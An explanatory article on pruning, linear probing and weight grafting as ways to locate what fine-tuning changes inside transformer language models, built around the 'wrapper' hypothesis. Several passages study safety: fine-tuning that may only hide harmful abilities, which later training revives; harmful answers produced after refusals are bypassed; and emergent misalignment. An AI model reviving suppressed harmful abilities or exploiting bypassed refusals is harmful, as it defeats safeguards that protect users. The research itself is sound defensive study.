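# Pruning and linear probing for locating fine-tuned features in transformers

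## Fine-tuning, neurons, blocks and three meanings of "where"

Pruning and linear probing are methods for examining the inside of a neural network. In pruning, a researcher sets selected weights or units to zero and observes how the network's behaviour changes. In linear probing, the researcher trains a simple classifier on the network's internal activity to test whether that activity predicts some property of the input. Both methods are older than today's language models. Researchers now use them on transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, to locate the changes produced by fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose.

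The question also matters for safety. Developers fine-tune models to follow instructions and to avoid producing toxic or dangerous text. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) warned in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* that if such training only adds a small amount of computation that hides an unwanted ability, later training on an unrelated task may accidentally remove that computation.

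### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of blocks then updates the vector at each token position. Every block has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector; each computes a new one and adds it on. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, block $l$ updates the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ in two steps:

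$$m_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^{l} = m_i^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(m_i^{l})$$

The running vector is the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that added information stays there unless a later block removes it. A feature that block 3 adds may therefore still be readable at block 10, even if blocks 4 to 10 did not help compute it. After the last block, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

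The MLP is itself a sum. Each of its hidden units, or neurons, has an input vector $w_{\mathrm{in}}$ and an output vector $w_{\mathrm{out}}$. The neuron's activation $n_u$ depends on how well the stream matches the input vector, and the neuron adds its output vector to the stream in proportion to that activation:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(m) = \sum_u n_u \, w_{\mathrm{out},u}, \qquad n_u = g(m \cdot w_{\mathrm{in},u})$$

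Here $g$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Setting one neuron to zero deletes one term of the sum and leaves that MLP's other terms unchanged, but every later block then receives a slightly different input. According to Elhage and colleagues, a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the output vectors of different neurons must overlap. Jain and colleagues use the word "neuron" differently, counting any row of a weight matrix as one.

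### Fine-tuning

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. After each batch of examples, an optimiser moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss (the prediction error). The learning rate sets the size of the step. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller and narrower dataset. Jain and colleagues reserve the term for training at a learning rate that is often 10 to 1,000 times smaller than the pretraining average, as is common practice.

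A low learning rate keeps the weights close to their old values but does not confine the change to one region. According to *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026), developers usually update large portions of the network even when they want the model to learn a single fact or rule. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a less resource-intensive method, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. These matrices are commonly added in every block, so much LoRA training also affects large portions of the network.

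### Pruning and probing

Pruning began as a way to make networks smaller and easier to understand. In 1988 Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, defined the relevance of unit $i$ as the error that the network makes without the unit minus the error that it makes with it:

$$\rho_i = E_{\text{without } i} - E_{\text{with } i}$$

Measuring a unit's relevance exactly takes a full pass through the training data, so they estimated it from a derivative and removed the units with the lowest scores. In one small test, a network had four inputs and needed only the first. Training still gave the second and third inputs sizeable weights (1.23 and 0.83, against 3.15 for the first) because both correlated with the right answer, yet their relevance was close to zero. A large weight therefore doesn't prove that removing an input would hurt the network's performance. Researchers looking for fine-tuned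 features reverse the procedure by deleting the few units they suspect of carrying the change and checking whether the behaviour reverts. Deleting a unit sets its output to zero, but other replacement values are possible. Ablation is the general term for overwriting a component's output with something uninformative.

Linear probes come from work on image classifiers. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, took the activations $h_k$ at layer $k$ of a network and fitted a classifier of the form

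$$f_k(h_k) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

where softmax turns scores into probabilities. Only $W$ and $b$ are open to training; the network itself stays untouched, which is why they compared probes to thermometers placed at many points. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell from 94% at the first of sixteen measuring points to 31% at the last. Later layers cannot have held more information about the picture, since each layer computes only from what earlier ones pass on. What improved was the ease with which a linear classifier could pick out the right class. (In a transformer, attention can also bring in fresh information from other positions.) A probe score needs a baseline, too: on handwritten digits, the random layers of a completely untrained network were enough to cut probe error from 8% to 2%.

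Researchers usually train one probe on a transformer's residual stream after each block and plot accuracy against depth in a per-block probe curve.

### Three questions in one word

"Where is the feature?" can mean three things. It can mean where a classifier can read the feature from the activations, which researchers test with probes. It can mean which components the behaviour depends on, so that removing them would change it, which researchers test with pruning and other interventions. Or it can mean which weights fine-tuning changed, which researchers find by subtracting the old weights from the new ones.

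Jain and colleagues fine-tuned a 12-block transformer to stop writing plot twists. The model had already learned to write children's stories that followed instructions in the prompt, such as "Twist" or "Bad Ending". In the harshest of their three fine-tuning recipes, they removed every story with a twist from the data and attached the "Twist" instruction to stories that had none. When asked for a twist, the resulting model wrote one in 12% of its stories, as counted by an automatic classifier, which matched the rate for a comparison model whose pretraining data had contained no twists.

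The probes gave a different result from the outputs. Probes trained on the activations at a story's last ten tokens could still detect at each depth whether the story contained a twist, almost as accurately as before fine-tuning, though accuracy fell somewhat more at the higher of two learning rates. The feature was therefore readable through much of the network's depth. Jain and colleagues never pruned this model, so it is unknown which components suppressed the twists. Suppose for illustration that a dozen neurons in the last blocks suppressed them, and that deleting those neurons would bring the twists back. The weight difference could well cover every block. One researcher could then report that the twist feature is at most of the network's depths, another that it is in twelve late neurons and a third that it is everywhere, and all of them would be right about what they had measured.

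Real cases of the mismatch occur in larger models. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared six pretrained models with further-trained versions. For each block, it measured how far the representations had moved relative to those of the rest of the model, and how much the weights had changed. The median rank correlation between the two across twelve comparisons was −0.014, or essentially no correlation. The researchers then copied a span of blocks from models trained for reasoning into instruction-tuned siblings. Spans chosen by the shift in representations raised mathematical accuracy by 3.2 to 5.1 percentage points on average, depending on the benchmark. They beat equally wide spans chosen by the size of the weight change in all 18 comparisons, so the amount of weight change was a poor guide to what the behaviour depended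 on.

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict this, probably because it measures change differently. In OLMo2-13B, the weights changed about twice as much in the last block as in the early ones, and blocks whose weights changed more also had larger shifts in representation (a correlation of −0.79 between weight change and similarity to the original). Zhao and colleagues compared each block's output directly with the same block's output before fine-tuning, and in a residual stream such differences can accumulate with depth whatever the later blocks do. Lee and colleagues compared each block's place in the pattern of similarities among all blocks. Zhao and colleagues also found that the blocks that changed most were not the most useful ones to train. In the smaller OLMo2-7B, adapters in a single intermediate fifth of the blocks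 reached 37.5% on a set of school mathematics problems, against 28% for adapters in every block.

Where a feature is located also depends on token position as well as depth, since every block computes a separate state at every position. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters with LoRA and copied their stored attention states into the original models. Habits such as always replying in German largely transferred. For these, it was enough that the fine-tuned model had processed the prompt, and the original weights could generate the answer. Skills such as extracting records in a fixed format mostly did not transfer and depended on the new weights while the answer was being written. The division was less clear at higher learning rates and with full fine-tuning.

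The weights that cause a change and the states that carry it can even lie at different depths. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether a German text came from a human or an AI, and found that post-training (the fine-tuning stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant) made their answers worse on average. In two models with published intermediate checkpoints, the weights responsible were in the early blocks. From the middle of the network onward, the states that carried the change were at the positions after the text, where the prompt asks its question. A probe on the text's own tokens at those depths would have read the wrong positions.

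### New behaviour and hidden old ability

The target of the search is also ambiguous, because fine-tuning adds a behaviour and may also hide an ability that the model had before. The plot-twist model has a new tendency to leave twists out and an old ability to recognise and write them. The probes just described test recognition, and a model might recognise twists without being able to write them.

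When Jain and colleagues retrained the model on stories with twists, the share of its stories with a twist rose from 12% to 44% or 56% within 30 steps, depending on the learning rate of the earlier fine-tuning. The comparison model, which also started at 12% but had never been trained on twists, reached 31%. After 300 steps, the retrained model reached 69% to 81% and the comparison model 44%. Something useful for writing twists had evidently survived in the retrained model, but this advantage alone is not enough to locate it.

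A simpler task separates the two targets more clearly. Jain and colleagues pretrained a small transformer to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned it to count only b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more b than a, so a model could answer correctly by counting the a's as before and adding one. The new behaviour is the answer it now gives, and the old ability is the count of a, which no longer appears in the output. Jain and colleagues define a model as having a capability if a linear readout at some block yields the right result, whatever the model finally outputs, so the fine-tuned model can still have the old ability.

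Studies of fine-tuning look either for the components that produce the new behaviour or for those that hide the old ability. Deleting the first kind should make performance on the new task collapse, while deleting the second should restore performance on the old one. Jain and colleagues chose which neurons to prune by their effect on the old task, so they were looking for neurons that interfered with counting a's. A search for the neurons that the new task needs could return a different set.

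Fine-tuning can also do the opposite and bring a hidden ability into use. Laubrock found that, for statements with and without negation, probes could distinguish true from false almost perfectly in every model, while several pretrained models answered badly until post-training corrected them. A feature that a probe finds after fine-tuning may therefore have existed long before the behaviour that now uses it, and the only way to tell is to compare with the pretrained model.

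### Three views of the change

Jain and colleagues hold that fine-tuning usually leaves pretrained abilities in place and adds a small, localised transformation on top, a "wrapper", which pruning can find and remove. They also hold that probes at successive blocks reveal what a fine-tuned model still represents even where its answers no longer show it, a view Laubrock largely supports for the texts that a model reads. In 2024, Andrew Lee and colleagues and Yushi Yang and colleagues studied models trained on human-style preferences to avoid toxic text. Both groups hold that this training makes small shifts across many neurons, so no handful of neurons accounts for the new behaviour.

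## The view that fine-tuning adds a small part that pruning can find

The letter-counting model of Jain and colleagues illustrates their wrapper hypothesis. Reusing the count of a's and adding one changes the weights much less than building a second counter, and fine-tuning at a low learning rate tends to make small changes. If a few neurons perform the step that adds one, deleting them should restore the old count.

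### Capabilities, relevance and wrappers

To make the hypothesis precise, Jain and colleagues split every input into two parts, $x = (x_i, x_d)$. The identifier $x_i$ specifies an operation, such as "count a", and $x_d$ is the data for that operation, here a string of letters. A capability $C$ is a function $f_C$ from data to answers. A model $M$ with $L$ blocks has the capability if, for every input with the right identifier, a linear readout at some block gives the right answer:

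$$\mathrm{Read}_l(M(x)) = f_C(x_d) \quad \text{for some } l \le L$$

The definition applies only to a stated range of inputs, just as an 8-bit adder can add only 8-bit numbers. Jain and colleagues call the definition an idealisation that real abilities will not meet perfectly.

An old capability can help with a new task if some function $g$ turns its result, $f_C(x_d)$, into the required answer, $g(f_C(x_d))$. The capability is strongly relevant if this output is correct for every case the new task covers, and weakly relevant if it is correct on the fine-tuning examples but fails elsewhere. For example, if the task is to continue a film review in the same mood, recognising sentiment is strongly relevant. Spotting negation words is only weakly relevant, because "not" often signals a bad review but "definitely not bad" is praise.

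For weakly relevant capabilities, Jain and colleagues could often identify particular neurons or layers in the later half of the model that seemed to carry out $g$. They call such a $g$ a wrapper, and they call the old capability "revived" if removing the wrapper makes the model good at the old task again. The hypothesis fails if fine-tuning damages $f_C$ itself, so that removing $g$ uncovers nothing useful, or if it spreads $g$ over so many components that no small deletion removes it.

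### The first-order pruning score

A researcher could look for the wrapper by deleting each neuron in turn and rerunning the model, but this is slow. Gradients give an estimate for every weight at once. Let $\mathcal{L}(w)$ be the loss as a function of a single weight $w$, with all other weights fixed. A first-order Taylor expansion treats the loss as a straight line with the slope it has at the current value of $w$:

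$$\mathcal{L}(0) \approx \mathcal{L}(w) + (0 - w)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}$$

Setting the weight to zero therefore changes the loss by about

$$\mathcal{L}(0) - \mathcal{L}(w) \approx -\,w\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}$$

If the product of weight and gradient is positive, deleting the weight should lower the loss, so the weights with the largest positive products are the most promising to prune. The left-hand side is Mozer and Smolensky's relevance, applied to one weight. They used it to find units that a network could do without, whereas Jain and colleagues look for units whose removal would improve the network's performance.

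Suppose that a fine-tuned model outputs the number of a's plus a single weight $w$, and that training has brought $w$ to 0.9. For a string with seven a's and eight b's, the output is 7.9. Take half the squared error as the loss, for simplicity. On the old task the right answer is 7, so the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9)^2 = 0.405$ and the gradient is 0.9. The score is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. It is positive, so the weight is a candidate for pruning, and setting it to zero does remove the error completely. (The loss falls by 0.405, half the estimate, because the slope flattens on the way to zero.)

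On the new task the right answer is 8. The gradient is now −0.1 and the score is −0.09, so deleting the same weight should hurt performance. Whether a weight appears to hurt or help depends on the task used to compute the loss.

Jain and colleagues turn the score into a procedure with a single pruning step:

1. Put the identifier of the old task in front of a string and run the fine-tuned model on it.
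2. Compute the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of prediction error, between the output and the correct answer to the old task.
3. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to every weight.
4. Multiply each weight by its gradient. For a neuron, add up the products along its row of the weight matrix.
5. Select the $K$ weights or neurons with the highest scores.
6. Set all of them to zero and return the model.

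The procedure computes the scores only once, so it ignores how one deletion changes the effect of the next. It also leaves all other weights as they were after fine-tuning, which is the main strength of pruning as evidence that an ability survived. Retraining might rebuild a lost skill, but deleting a few of a model's roughly 10,000 rows is very unlikely to create one.

### The counting experiment

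The letter-counting model has about 3 million parameters in 6 blocks. Its strings come from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that a program applies at random until only letters remain. Pretraining covered five kinds of task, including counting a letter in the last 40 positions of a string and finding the position of a letter's sixth occurrence.

Jain and colleagues varied how often each letter was the one to count during pretraining. In the most skewed setting, the letter was a in 99.9% of counting tasks, b in 0.1% and c in none. An intermediate setting used 90%, 10% and none, and the most even used 50%, 30% and 20%. After 200,000 steps of pretraining, the model with 0.1% b's counted them correctly in only 27.1% of strings, so its count of a's was the obvious ability for fine-tuning to build on. The model with 30% b's already had a strongly relevant ability, since it counted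 b's with 99.9% accuracy.

They then fine-tuned each model for 10,000 steps to count b's. They planted the correlation (one more b than a) in 0%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the fine-tuning strings. The two main learning rates were $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$, a tenth and a hundredth of the average rate in pretraining, and further runs used $10^{-4}$.

The clearest case was a model that had little practice at counting b's and was fine-tuned at the lowest learning rate, with the planted correlation in every fine-tuning string. After fine-tuning, it counted b's correctly in 99.9% of test strings that had the correlation and in none of those that lacked it. It had evidently learned to count a's and add one. Its accuracy at counting a's in strings without the correlation fell from 100% before fine-tuning to 2.3% after. Pruning 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count a's and correspondingly reduced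 its accuracy on the new task, as expected if pruning deleted a step that adds one. The probes and the retraining experiments of Jain and colleagues also suggested that the count of a's survived fine-tuning.

Whether pruning revealed a wrapper depended largely on the learning rate. For the model with little training in counting b's, pruning revealed one at $10^{-6}$ whatever the share of correlated strings in the fine-tuning data. At $10^{-5}$ it did so only if some of the strings had the correlation, and at $10^{-4}$ only if all of them did. Jain and colleagues found no wrapper after fine-tuning at $10^{-4}$ on uncorrelated strings, which produced a model that counted b's in such strings with 100% accuracy and a's with 9.5%. Either fine-tuning had overwritten the mechanism for counting a's, or whatever blocked it was too spread out for pruning to remove.

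Models that had often counted b's in pretraining needed a wrapper less, although pruning could find one in some of them too. At the lowest learning rate, such a model still counted a's with 97.6% accuracy after fine-tuning on fully correlated strings, so pruning had little to restore. With a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and uncorrelated strings, Jain and colleagues found what they call an inhibitor, a part that blocks the old ability without using it. Pruning only partly undid the inhibitor, and mainly in the model with the longest pretraining.

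The experiment therefore supports the wrapper hypothesis most strongly where its design provided a shortcut and a low learning rate made the model more likely to learn it. It is hard to know how often real fine-tuning data offer a shortcut as simple as adding 1.

### Compiled models

In a second set of experiments, Jain and colleagues used Tracr, a software library that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so they knew from the start how each model worked. They compiled a three-block transformer that counts a's, added a little random noise to its weights to make training stable, and fine-tuned it to count b's.

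When the fine-tuning data contained the planted correlation, setting one weight to zero could raise accuracy at counting a's by more than 60%. A model can raise its accuracy just by always giving the most common answer, so Jain and colleagues checked the spread of answers after pruning and found that the model still gave many different counts. The result held at learning rates of $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-3}$. These rates are not comparable with those above because these runs used a different optimiser.

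The wrapper may have been as small as one weight partly because the model was compiled with Tracr. Compiled models have unusually sparse weights and keep each step of the program in its own place, and nothing in ordinary training requires this. The hypothesis failed for another compiled model at higher learning rates. This model sorted the letters of a string in its first block and read out the fifth largest in its last block. Fine-tuning it to report a different rank damaged the sorting step at learning rates of $10^{-3}$ or above. At $10^{-4}$, the sorting survived while the readout changed.

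### What blocks an ability and what computes it

The loss in these tests came from the old task, so pruning finds what blocks the old ability, not the ability itself. Deleting the neurons that count a's would make the old task harder, so those neurons should have negative scores and lie at the opposite end of the ranking.

A search for the neurons that the new task needs could return mostly neurons that the model already had before fine-tuning, because the new answers depend on both the old counter and the wrapper that fine-tuning added, and deleting either would ruin them.

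Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that let a chat model write harmful answers once a user has got past its refusals. They computed the same product of weight and gradient, this time from the loss on harmful answers, and selected the weights with the most negative scores, at the opposite end of the ranking. They also scored the weights on a second dataset of ordinary instructions and excluded those that matter for general use.

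Zeroing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of all weights (40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-weight model) sharply reduced harmful answers across several methods of bypassing refusals. Most other abilities stayed largely intact, though the models followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests. Zeroing the next-ranked weights or a random set of similar size did not reproduce the effect.

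The separation was clearer in models that had gone through alignment training, the part of fine-tuning that teaches them to refuse, than in their pretrained versions. It emerged gradually across successive checkpoints of OLMo3-7B, especially after training on preferences between answers. Fine-tuning can therefore cause a change that can be located by pruning very few weights, even in models thousands of times larger than the letter counter. These weights support the unwanted ability, whereas a wrapper would hide it, so they are not a wrapper. Orgad and colleagues also could not separate factual knowledge in the same way. When they trained the pruned models on a few harmful examples, the unwanted behaviour largely returned, which suggests that pruning had broken a route to the answers but left the underlying knowledge in place.

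They also studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Pruning a small set of weights before fine-tuning reduced the general bad behaviour, while the model still learned the narrow one. In most cases, pruning weights selected with one narrow dataset also reduced the general bad behaviour caused by fine-tuning on another. Pruning can therefore separate parts of what looks like a single effect of fine-tuning.

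### Other ways to choose what to prune

Gradients are not the only guide. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, ranked neurons by how active they are on two datasets, one for a skill to remove and one for the skills to keep:

$$\text{score}(n) = \frac{\text{importance of } n \text{ on the removal data}}{\text{importance of } n \text{ on the retention data} + \epsilon}$$

They usually measured a neuron's importance by its average absolute activation. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. They deleted the top-scoring 2% of MLP neurons, recomputed the scores and repeated, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a deleted part. In the 6.7-billion-parameter version of OPT, a language model from Meta, reducing accuracy at predicting computer code by about 35% also reduced accuracy on general text by 5%. When code accuracy fell by about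 80%, general-text accuracy fell by 20%. Separating Python from other programming languages was harder.

In the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT, the kind of neuron also mattered. The largest gap between the two losses was 59.6 percentage points when Pochinkov and Schoots pruned MLP neurons and 28.4 when they pruned attention neurons. In Pythia, another family of language models, the two gaps were almost equal. Unlike the gradient score, an activity score does not measure a neuron's effect on the prediction. A neuron can be highly active on code without affecting the prediction, or while making it worse. Jain and colleagues could not have used activity alone to identify the neurons that interfered with counting a's.

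Integrated gradients keep the link to the output and correct the straight-line assumption of the first-order score. Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, average the gradient over the whole path from zero to the weight's actual value $\hat{w}$:

$$\mathrm{IG} = \hat{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M(\alpha \hat{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

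Here $M$ is the model's score for its highest-scoring answer. For a single weight, the formula gives the exact effect of moving that weight from zero to its full value. For the loss in the example above, the average gradient along the path is 0.45, and multiplying it by 0.9 gives the true change, 0.405.

Ali and colleagues used this score to find neurons that push a model towards confident answers. They then pruned the top-ranked neurons in one layer, using ten examples to choose both the layer and how many neurons to remove. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the accuracy of Llama-2-7B-chat rose from 70.5% to 78.1%, while random pruning left it at 70.5%. Three other instruction-tuned models also improved in all six of their tests. These gains are consistent with the idea that pruning can remove interference with an ability the model already has. But the method does not show that the interference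 came from fine-tuning, because the model could equally have learned a bad shortcut during pretraining. The smallest set of neurons considered for pruning was also sizeable, at 5% of a layer, or about 550 neurons in Llama-2-7B-chat.

All these methods score neurons one by one. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, instead train a set of masks together, one for each block, attention head, MLP and neuron. A mask $m$ between 0 and 1 mixes a component's normal output with its output on an altered input:

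$$h = m\, h_{\text{clean}} + (1 - m)\, h_{\text{corrupted}}$$

If the original sentence says that a war started in 1950, for example, the altered one might say 1901. Training keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones and adds a penalty for every open mask, so the masks on components that the task does not need gradually close. After training, the researchers round each mask to 0 or 1. Training the masks together accounts for combined effects that scoring each component separately would miss. This method finds a small set of components to keep, whereas Jain and colleagues look for a small set to remove.

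The size of this set depended heavily on the task. The model needed all its MLPs to work out which of two people in a sentence receives an object, but removing most of them did little harm when the task was to choose a year later than a given one. Haider and colleagues also found that many neurons inside seemingly important components were irrelevant, so a method that can only keep or discard a whole MLP may greatly overstate how much of the model a behaviour depends on.

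### Grafting and the test of sufficiency

Deleting a component tests whether a behaviour needs it, not whether the component alone can produce the behaviour. Orgad and colleagues make this point about their own results, noting that a model collapses when it keeps only the weights they identified and all others are set to zero.

Grafting tests sufficiency. Instead of deleting part of the fine-tuned model, researchers copy a few fine-tuned weights into the pretrained one. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, describe the copied weights by a mask $\gamma$ with one entry, 0 or 1, for each weight:

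$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (1 - \gamma) \odot \theta_{\text{pretrained}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The grafted model has the fine-tuned value where the mask is 1 and the pretrained value everywhere else. To find a good mask, they started with one that selected the weights that had changed most in fine-tuning. They then let its entries take values between 0 and 1 and adjusted them for 100 steps to lower the task loss, keeping the pretrained and fine-tuned weights fixed.

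They tested 13 text-classification tasks on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. For every task, a graft of at most 0.01% of the weights, fewer than 8,500, recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. The graft scored 92.4% on classifying the sentiment of film reviews, compared with 92.3% for the fully fine-tuned model, and 84.7% on judging whether a sentence answers a question, compared with 88.0%. Copying the weights that had changed most worked much less well at this size, so how much a weight changed was again a poor guide to its importance.

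This strongly supports the claim that fine-tuning adds something small, where "small" describes the change to the pretrained model. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the remaining weights to zero instead of their pretrained values, even keeping 90% of the weights failed to preserve the skill. The graft therefore works only on top of an almost complete pretrained model.

The results depended heavily on the optimiser. The main experiments used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight separately, they found no sparse graft that performed well. The rescaling probably spreads the change across more weights, because those with small gradients move almost as far as the others. Adding a small penalty on the total movement of the weights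 made sparse grafts possible again.

The letter-counting model was also fine-tuned with AdamW, but a few deletions were enough to restore its old ability. The two results are compatible because a few neurons may be necessary for blocking an old ability even if no set of a few thousand weights is sufficient for a whole new skill.

Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned one model on eight datasets together and found a separate graft for each task, with little overlap between them. Each graft helped with its own task and a few similar ones. These results held even with AdamW and no penalty. They suggest that learning many tasks together makes a model more likely to keep the skills separate.

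Showing that a set of weights is sufficient doesn't show that it is necessary, because a different set might work equally well. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, therefore also tested the complement by grafting everything except the part under study. They taught four language models invented facts about which actors had appeared together in films, then switched between pretrained and fine-tuned weights at different token positions. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer was sufficient to nearly match the fully fine-tuned model. Together, the two positions were also necessary, because using the fine-tuned weights everywhere else left accuracy near zero.

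Either place alone was sometimes enough, however. The model could attach the new fact to the actor's name as it read the name, or recall the fact just before answering. This is a problem for methods that only delete, because removing one of two routes to the same answer may change little, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the deleted part had no role. The localisation was also small only in the number of token positions, since each graft replaced all the model's weights at those positions. When Nief and colleagues divided up the recall route, they found that it used attention as well as the MLPs of the final layers.

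### How small the change is in larger models

Evidence from larger models supports the claim that fine-tuning makes a separable change more than the claim that the change is tiny. *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025) compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B after pruning both with a rule that ignores tasks and keeps the MLP neurons with the widest range of weights. The tuned model's score on an instruction-following test fell by 22.7 points to 13.7%, the same score as the equally pruned pretrained model. The paper concludes that pruning removed only what tuning had added. This is plausible, but two models can reach the same low score for different reasons.

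*Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) studied language models specialised for particular tasks. Removing the neurons judged most critical for a task, about 10% of the total, made performance on that task collapse, while performance on unrelated tasks stayed largely stable. These neurons were specialised, but they made up a far larger part of the network than 15 rows.

The added part may also be small in a way that neuron counts don't measure. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) broke the weight changes from fine-tuning into independent patterns of different strengths. Most looked like random noise, while a few much stronger ones carried the change that served the new task. The study used this structure to recover abilities that fine-tuning had damaged, such as mathematical reasoning in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medicine. The method required no retraining and was meant to keep the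 medical gains. In the letter-counting model, by contrast, restoring the old task meant losing the new one. A single strong pattern can involve every row of a weight matrix, so even a change made up of very few patterns may not be confined to a small group of neurons that pruning could delete.

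## The view that per-block probes show what a fine-tuned model still represents

Pruning may fail when a change spreads through a whole weight matrix, but researchers can still use a probe to test whether the activations predict the old answer. Since Jain and colleagues define a capability by a linear readout, they can count a successful probe as direct evidence that the capability survived. Researchers have since tested this view on artificial grammars, bilingual text and chat models with up to 32 billion parameters.

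### Fitting one probe per block

Let $h_l(x)$ be the residual stream after block $l$ at a chosen token of the input $x$, and let $y$ be the label to predict, such as the number of a's in a string. The probe for block $l$ is the kind of classifier that Alain and Bengio used:

$$P_l(y \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_l\, h_l(x) + b_l\big)_y$$

The researcher fits $W_l$ and $b_l$ on $N$ labelled inputs by minimising the prediction error, usually with a small penalty on large weights so that the probe does not simply memorise its examples:

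$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log P_l(y_n \mid x_n) + \lambda \lVert W_l \rVert^2$$

The full procedure is as follows:

1. Freeze the fine-tuned model, so that training the probe cannot alter it.
2. Run the model on labelled inputs and save the residual stream after every block at the chosen token.
3. Train a separate classifier on the saved vectors from each block.
4. Measure each classifier's accuracy on inputs that it has not seen.
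5. Plot accuracy against block number.
6. Do the same with the model as it was before fine-tuning.

For the letter counter, Jain and colleagues trained six probes, one per block, on the residual stream at the answer token, for 4,000 steps each. The choice of token matters because a state in these models depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so a probe at the first letter of a string could not be used to count the a's in the rest.

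### Reading the curve

A rise in probe accuracy from one block to the next means the later block has made the feature easier to read. Its attention layer may have brought in information from earlier tokens, or its MLP may have turned information already there into a form that a linear classifier can use. A plateau means only that the feature stays readable, perhaps across blocks that do nothing with it. If accuracy falls, a later block may have cancelled the feature, obscured it with other signals or recoded it nonlinearly. The feature may still be readable at another token.

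Probe accuracy can fall in the last blocks even without fine-tuning, because those blocks have to prepare the scores for the next token. Suppose that probes on a pretrained six-block model reach 20%, 55%, 90%, 95%, 90% and 70%, and that after fine-tuning they reach 20%, 55%, 90%, 93%, 75% and 45%. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy at the last block by 25 points. The 48-point fall between the fourth block and the last in the fine-tuned model overstates the effect, because accuracy also falls there in the pretrained model. The two sets of results first differ clearly at block 5, but the weights that changed need not be in that block. Fine-tuning may have changed an earlier block's output in a way that these probes don't measure but that affects block 5.

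Researchers can also either train new probes on the fine-tuned model or reuse probes trained before fine-tuning. New probes can find a feature in any linear form, while the old ones, kept frozen, succeed only if the feature still lies along roughly the same direction. If new probes succeed where the old ones fail, fine-tuning has changed how the model encodes the feature without removing it.

### The surviving count and the missing twists

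Jain and colleagues probed for the number of a's in strings without the planted correlation, because if every string had one more b than a, a probe could have computed the number of a's from the number of b's. In most settings, the fine-tuned model's curve followed the pretrained model's. It dropped only when the model had little training in counting b's and the learning rate was $10^{-5}$, the higher of the two main rates. At $10^{-6}$, where pruning restored the old count most clearly, probing also showed it intact.

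Jain and colleagues also tried to remove the count by fine-tuning models to answer with the number of b's whenever the prompt asked for the number of a's. Probes could still recover the number of a's, though less well in the same setting as before.

In another experiment, the pretraining data contained three interchangeable symbols for the instruction "count". The first appeared with every letter and the other two only with the letter a. After fine-tuning with the first symbol to count b's, the model no longer counted a's when the prompt used that symbol. It still counted a's perfectly with either of the other symbols if it had often counted b's in pretraining. The probes found the number of a's around the middle blocks even when the prompt used the first symbol and the model's answer was wrong.

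The story-writing models, which had 91 million parameters, were harder to measure. A story with a twist may contain phrases such as "something unexpected happened", which a model would represent even if it had never learned what a twist is, so chance accuracy is too low a baseline. Jain and colleagues instead used the probe curve of a model pretrained on data with twists as the upper bound, and that of a model pretrained on data without any as the lower bound. If fine-tuning had erased the feature, the fine-tuned model's curve should have dropped towards the lower bound.

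The accuracy of probes for twists stayed near the upper bound for all three fine-tuning recipes. Probes for other features, such as foreshadowing and bad endings, had almost the same accuracy on every model. The gap between the two bounds was therefore specific to twists, not a general difference in quality between the reference models.

These probes tested only whether the models could recognise twists. To check whether the ability to write them had also survived, Jain and colleagues retrained the models on stories with twists, which they call reverse fine-tuning. The table gives the share of stories with a twist after each number of retraining steps. "Filtering" means removing twist stories from the fine-tuning data, "relabelling" means also presenting foreshadowing stories as twist stories, and "false instructions" is the harshest recipe.

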